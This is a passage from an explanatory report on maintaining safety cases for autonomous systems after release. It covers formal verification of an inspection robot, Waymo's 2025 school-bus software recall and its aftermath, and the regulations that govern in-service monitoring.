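4. In the impact analysis, they follow the links between claims and evidence and classify each claim as valid, invalid or uncertain.
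5. They rank the invalid and uncertain claims by cost and safety criticality, and choose a proof, a simulation or a manual review for each.
6. Once they have the new evidence, they close the claim, increase its version number and restore or adjust the monitor's threshold.

The plan is to automate the cheap work, such as repeating a model check, and leave claims with serious consequences to people.

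The ranking in step 5 needs more detail because cost and criticality can lead to opposite rankings. Suppose a workshop has replaced the cameras on the cars that use the pedestrian detector. Checking that the test platform still represents the cars takes 10 days, and repeating the tests for SR1, the limit on missed pedestrians, takes 60. SR1 is the more critical claim. But if there is a 30% chance that the platform check leads to another hardware change, starting with the SR1 tests would waste 18 days on average. Dependencies between claims therefore matter as well as the framework's two factors, cost and criticality.

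Better tests may justify changing the threshold in step 6, but engineers who raise it mainly to stop the alarms are causing the practical drift that Denney and Pai describe. A reviewer could guard against this by approving the new evidence before seeing how the new threshold would affect the number of alarms.

### What Abeywickrama and colleagues built

Only the design-time phase exists. For the inspection robot, Abeywickrama and colleagues modelled the controller in RoboChart, a notation for robot software, and checked it with the program FDR4. One check confirmed that the component switching between the robot's three modes can never reach a state with no next step, and that it always behaves the same way in the same circumstances. The untimed version of the model had 209 states and 415 transitions.

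FDR4 does not account for chance events such as a sudden rise in radiation. The researchers therefore built a second model in the program PRISM to calculate how likely the robot is to complete its route, enter a forbidden area or run low on battery.

The researchers also wrote a plugin that connects PRISM to the safety argument. When an engineer saves the file of properties to check, the plugin runs PRISM, reads the results and generates a new GSN diagram with one claim for each property. This removes copying errors and keeps the diagram consistent with the latest results. Engineers still have to link the FDR4 results by hand and manually add the marks for later phases to the generated diagram.

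The plugin cannot tell whether a property expresses what engineers meant. One property is meant to guarantee that warning-level radiation always makes the robot switch to its slower mode. As printed, it is

P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 ∧ sw = 1)]

where F means "at some time", *rad* = 1 means warning-level radiation and *sw* = 1 means the slower mode. The formula requires the two to occur together at least once in a mission. A robot that ignored its first warning and reacted to its second would satisfy it. A robot that always reacted correctly would fail it if some missions encountered no warning-level radiation. The plugin would copy either result into the safety argument, where it would look like evidence about every warning.

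The runtime monitors, confidence updates and automated impact analysis are future work, so the example shows only that software can keep part of an argument consistent with its design models. It does not test whether a monitor on a working robot would reopen the right claim, or how long engineers would need to close it again.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Waymo's recall over school buses is a well-documented example of all these stages. In Texas, as in many places, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. Waymo's recall filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains why some of its cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on. The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the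 cars predicted other road users' behavior, and as a result a car could classify itself as blocking the school bus and move off to clear the way.

A change to one function broke a claim about another, which is the kind of side effect that makes safety cases hard to maintain. Links between claims and components would have exposed the problem only if someone had linked the claim about behaviour near school buses to the prediction software.

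The first event that Waymo later attributed to this fault occurred on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo's field monitoring picked up the event, and in October engineers investigated a rise in the rate of such events and found the cause. Nobody had been hurt, so the fleet-wide rate had worked as a leading indicator.

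People outside the company found the problem independently. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta, also on September 22, in which a car passed close to students getting off the bus. The agency learned of it from a media report and opened an investigation on October 17. It thought similar incidents had probably happened before, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

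The Atlanta case prompted the Austin Independent School District to review video from its bus cameras. Its bus drivers had not reported any violations, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The cameras recorded the cars' behaviour independently of the cars' own sensors. The cars' monitors usually lack such a record.

Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided on October 30 to issue a correction without waiting for the next regular release. The company installed it gradually between November 5 and 17, finishing 56 days after the first known event. The fleet drove roughly 16 million miles in those 56 days. Installation was quick because Waymo owned all 3,067 affected vehicles and did not have to ask anyone to visit a workshop.

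In a letter of November 20, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD's lawyers demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had completed further updates and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. They had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, a car had driven past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

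Waymo disagreed with the district's risk assessment and declined to restrict its fleet. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses. In impact-assessment terms, Waymo rebutted the challenge. The rebuttal depended on the correction working, and at that point the correction had been on every car for only a few days. A temporary limit during school-bus hours would have been easy to define, though it would have removed service for about eight hours of each school day.

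On November 24, NHTSA also asked Waymo whether it had paused operations, whether it had a suitable fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided on December 2 to issue a recall, and the company filed it on December 10, more than three weeks after the last car had received the update. The recall therefore put the correction on the public record but did not change the cars further.

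### Did the correction work?

In its letter, the district cited five violations after November 5 as proof that the update had failed. Waymo had written to reassure the district on that date, but it was only the first day of the installation. The videos described in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* end on November 14, so all five violations could have involved cars that still ran the old software. The violations show that Waymo reassured the district too early, but they do not show that the new software was faulty.

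Later violations are stronger evidence. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* reports a violation on December 1, two weeks after the last installation. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Austin had counted 24 violations in total by mid-January 2026.

These counts do not show whether the update reduced the danger. The district's letter gave an earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week. Allowing three weeks for holidays, there were a little over five school weeks between November 17 and mid-January, so an unchanged rate would have produced about eight violations. Austin counted five, and a count of five or fewer would occur about 19% of the time even without improvement. The number of cars or trips may also have changed.

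One of the later incidents had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo car without passengers that stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin on January 12. The car asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and nobody was hurt.

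The November correction could not have prevented this, because it changed how the software weighed blocking a bus against staying still, and here the car accepted a wrong answer from a human assistant. The car had already reached a safe state and had time to wait, so the handover failed because of that answer rather than time pressure. Waymo could reduce this risk by asking a second person before a car moves off near a possible school bus.

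Some earlier violations probably had other causes too. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the software fault, all between September 25 and November 14, while Austin had 19 violations. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025 (Education Week, 2026), so some of those may predate the August release. Correcting the software fault left open the general claim that the cars stay still for a loading school bus. Engineers who had reopened that claim would have had to look for every cause.

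On November 6, 2026, almost a year after the installation, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the correction was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. The agency has kept the total confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate rates before and after the update.

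Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March. NHTSA's statement and Waymo's reply can both be true, because the November 2025 update may have been insufficient and later changes may have worked. At Austin's earlier rate, the probability of even ten school weeks without a violation would be about 3 in 10 million. If the bus cameras kept running and the district kept issuing citations, the cars' behaviour in Austin has almost certainly improved. However, the November update did not end the violations, and it took further months of driving near children to find that out.

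### What rules require after release

None of the school-bus violations linked to the fault led to a collision, so a rule requiring only crash reports would not have alerted NHTSA to the problem. Standards and laws differ in what they require companies to monitor and report, and in whether they are binding.

| Text | Binding? | After release |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | No | A process for finding hazards in field data that were unknown at release |
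| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | No | Measures to keep AI components safe during operation |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | No | Guidance on the safety of automated driving, including after deployment |
| UL 4600 | No | Safety performance indicators tied to claims in the safety case |
| UN Regulation 185 (2026) | Yes, in countries that apply it | Monitoring during service, with reports of critical and significant occurrences |
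| EU rules of 2022 | Yes | In-service reports to authorities by makers of fully automated vehicles |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Yes, but it relies on further regulations | Government monitoring of how authorised vehicles perform |
| US Standing General Order 2021-01 | Yes | Reports of certain crashes |

The voluntary standards can still matter legally, for example if a contract requires one or a court uses one to judge whether a company was careful.

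UN Regulation 185 is the broadest of the binding rules. It covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle regulations. The draft required a safety case, in-service monitoring and an auditable safety management system covering the vehicle's whole life, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Whether passing a school bus without a collision counts as a critical or significant occurrence depends on how the regulation and the authorities define those terms.

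The regulation binds only some countries. Under the underlying treaty, an adopted regulation enters into force on a specified date for all parties except those that have objected or chosen not to apply it (United Nations, 2026). The UN forum also has a parallel global technical regulation for countries such as the United States that approve vehicles differently. It binds manufacturers only once a country has written it into national law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes the global regulation's requirements as including a safety case and monitoring after deployment.

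American rules currently rely more on reports of individual events. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and five days later filed the report required by the standing order, according to NHTSA (2026). Manufacturers must also report safety defects once they identify them, and this requirement produced the detailed account of the school-bus fault. In July 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on planned guidance that may cover safety cases, remote assistance and data monitoring. The comment period runs until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The guidance would not be binding.

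The inspection robot would come under nuclear regulators instead. The Canadian, British and American regulators have published joint principles on AI. Abeywickrama and colleagues read these as calling for monitoring throughout a system's life and for safety documents that are updated as the system changes.

None of these texts appears to require companies to measure assurance uncertainty, the doubt about whether the safety argument is complete and valid. UL 4600 comes closest because its indicators test claims, but they show only whether a value has crossed a limit, not how much confidence in the claim remains. UN Regulation 185 combines a safety case with in-service monitoring, so an auditor could ask how a manufacturer checks its assumptions. But a manufacturer could report every serious occurrence on time without ever checking whether its test images had correct labels.

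According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed amendments to the UN rules in October 2026. The amendments cover safety management and in-service monitoring, and would require an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures. Such a plan would matter most when the same faulty software runs on every car and the operator has to decide within hours whether to restrict them all.
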